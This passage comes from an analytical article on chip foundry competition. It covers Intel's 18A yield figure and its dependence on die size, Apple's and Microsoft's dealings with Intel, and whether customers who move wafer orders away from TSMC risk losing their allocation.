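Tan also said that 18A's yield had reached 70%. He did not specify the measure, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. Yield depends heavily on chip size. If defects fall at random and 70% of 100-square-millimetre chips have none, only about 6% of 800-square-millimetre chips will have none (0.7 to the eighth power). If the 70% is for the large chips, about 96% of the small ones are free of defects. The real gap is narrower because designers of large chips can rescue some faulty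 ones by switching off the damaged parts, but phone-chip and accelerator companies would still need to know which figure Tan meant.

Reports have also linked Apple to Intel's 18A-P process for future Mac chips, though neither company has confirmed a deal. The shortage may not be the main reason for Apple's interest. iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production* (2026) relays a report that the plan followed White House pressure during chip tariff negotiations. Chiam and colleagues expected companies that gave Intel work to earn goodwill from the US government.

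The need for CPUs is a more likely reason for cloud companies to turn to Intel. According to a Chinese account on ifeng, Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told reporters that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all struggling to get enough CPU capacity from TSMC. He was guessing who Intel's customer was, and also mentioned Nvidia and Apple.

Microsoft made an agreement with Intel on the same day, but it was separate from the 18A-P contract, according to *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (roughly "Intel secures its first outside 18A-P customer"; Park Ji-eun, 2026). As part of the agreement, Intel will supply Microsoft with Xeon server processors for several years. A cloud company that can't get enough processors of its own design from TSMC can buy finished ones like these instead of redesigning its own for another foundry.

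Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that Microsoft is the first company to commit publicly to Intel's EMIB packaging method. Microsoft will use EMIB for chips it designs for its Azure cloud service, but the companies have not said which chips or when. Moving only the packaging is a smaller step than changing foundry, because TSMC can still make the wafers. It shortens the wait for a company that lacks capacity in CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, but a company short of 3nm wafers still has to get them from TSMC.

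### Whether using a competitor angers TSMC

Wccftech suggested in March that companies might hesitate to use a second foundry because it "risks losing relations with TSMC". It cited no source and named no customer that this had happened to. The best-known possible example is Intel's lost discount, but Intel was also a future competitor.

Wei has said the opposite in public. When an analyst asked in April how TSMC would win back Tesla, which had given work to Samsung, he replied that Tesla and Intel were "still our customers" and that TSMC worked hard for every piece of business. According to Zhang, by October TSMC was negotiating with Tesla's side over Musk's planned Terafab factory, but Wei insisted that TSMC operate any fab they shared.

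Other customers don't seem to have suffered either. Six months after Chiam and colleagues reported Samsung's place in Nvidia's supply chain, DigiTimes's sources still described Nvidia as one of the two companies that dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. Socionext is a more useful example because it is much smaller. In July DigiTimes reported that Socionext was developing a chiplet, a small chip packaged with others, on TSMC's future A14 process. A month later Socionext announced its work with Intel. It evidently thought it could deal with both, though it is too early to know whether TSMC will treat it differently.

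Wei has welcomed outside packaging, and in July he also said TSMC would do whatever it could to help customers who had trouble with a competitor's packaging. But TSMC still sells the wafers when another company does the packaging, so these statements don't show how he would feel about a customer that took its wafer orders to Samsung.

A customer that moved orders to Samsung could lose its place at TSMC even if nobody there resented the move. Suppose a company needs 1,000 wafers a month and moves 300 of them to Samsung. TSMC will plan for the other 700 and sell the freed capacity to another customer. If Samsung's yields then disappoint, the company may have to wait a year or more during a shortage to get 300 wafers from TSMC again. Tesla avoids some of this risk by having both foundries make the same chips, but few companies can afford to design every chip twice.

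Fear of retaliation, justified or not, may still influence small designers. TSMC badly wants to keep Tesla and Nvidia as customers, while a company that buys a few thousand wafers a year has much less bargaining power. If such a company stayed with TSMC for fear of losing its allocation, it would be unlikely to say so publicly.
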